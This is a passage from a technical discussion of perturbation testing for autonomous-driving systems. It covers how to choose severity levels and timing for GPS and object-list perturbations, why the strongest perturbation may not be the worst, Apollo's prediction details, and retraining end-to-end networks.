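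A reasonable substitute is to ask whether the rest of the system still has enough correct information to respond safely. When the GPS position is wrong, lidar matching, the motion sensors or the detected lane lines may still be correct. When a truck vanishes from the object list, the planner may still receive raw lidar points or have a record of the truck from a second earlier. If the system fails despite having enough correct information, the test shows that it didn't use that information. If no correct information remains, the test can only confirm that the system had no backup, which is useful to know but doesn't help a developer compare two planners.

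Severity levels could be based on the system's own limits. For position data, these include the receiver's normal error, the smallest jump that the outlier test rejects, and the distance to the edge of the lane. For a missing object, one limit is how long the tracker keeps the object after detections stop. This time differs between systems, so a fixed list of five durations would not test them all equally.

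Perturbations can also be based on ordinary detector errors. Nascimento and colleagues point to statistical models that learn from recorded data how these errors persist over time. Such a model could generate more realistic flicker than deleting frames at random.

### Why the strongest perturbation may not be the worst

In the Passat road tests, the researchers began each camera perturbation at the highest severity and tried the lower levels only if the car failed. This saved a lot of driving, and it makes sense if a stronger perturbation always does more harm.

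That assumption was already doubtful for three camera perturbations (highlighted edges, zigzag lines and lightning), which did more harm offline at a lower severity than at the highest. The car completed the route with all three at the highest severity, so the researchers never tried the lower levels on the road.

For position data, the assumption could hide the most important failures. In the drift example, the confident filter rejects a 0.9-metre error but accepts one of 0.5 metres. A tester who began with a 5-metre offset would see the filter reject it, record a pass and move on. Starting at the lowest severity and stopping at the first failure avoids this problem but doesn't show whether a larger error would be safer, so a suite for position data should run every severity level.

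Timing is just as important. Lambertenghi and colleagues assigned each run one perturbation and one severity, but the take-over effect depends on how uncertain the filter is at a given moment, and the isolated planner failures depended on errors in particular frames. The search would therefore also need a start time and a duration. These are numbers, like offsets and drift rates, so the search could order them without the ranking that PerturbationDrive needed for fog and blur. It could still easily miss an isolated failure, because results at nearby settings would give little indication of a crash.

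The search would also need to measure more than the car's distance from the lane centre. Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than a metre to the car's estimated position in another nuScenes scene. The other vehicles then appeared in the wrong places, and the system predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car. This is a single illustration in the survey, and it included no planner that could respond to the prediction. But it shows how a position error could lead to unnecessary braking even if the car stayed in the middle of its lane.

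These effects also depend on details that simplified test systems leave out. Apollo smooths the recorded movement of objects before predicting their paths, and it may skip the prediction if an object is moving too slowly. Earlier attacks fooled a neural network that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. A shifted object that causes a badly wrong prediction in a research model might therefore have no effect in Apollo. Before concluding that a perturbation is dangerous, testers should run it on the complete driving software.

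### End-to-end models

The survey leaves out end-to-end models, so its graphs can't provide realism limits for them. The rows for missed, shifted, invented and flickering objects don't apply directly either, because these models may have no object list to edit.

The position rows apply only if the network uses position data, for example to steer towards target points. In that case, a tester could perturb the car's position before the software calculates where those points are, so that they all shift together.

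Perturbations could also help train such a network. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the Passat's camera network on a mix of normal and perturbed images, then tested it on drives in real sun glare, with raindrops or mud on the windscreen, and on wet ground. The retrained network completed all 12 drives, while the original completed one. Both networks had learned from drives on the same street, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

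Training with false positions might similarly teach a network to rely on its cameras when they conflict with a target point. But the network still needs target points to follow its route. If the training positions are wrong too often, it may learn to ignore the target points altogether, and the car would then stay in its lane but miss its turn.
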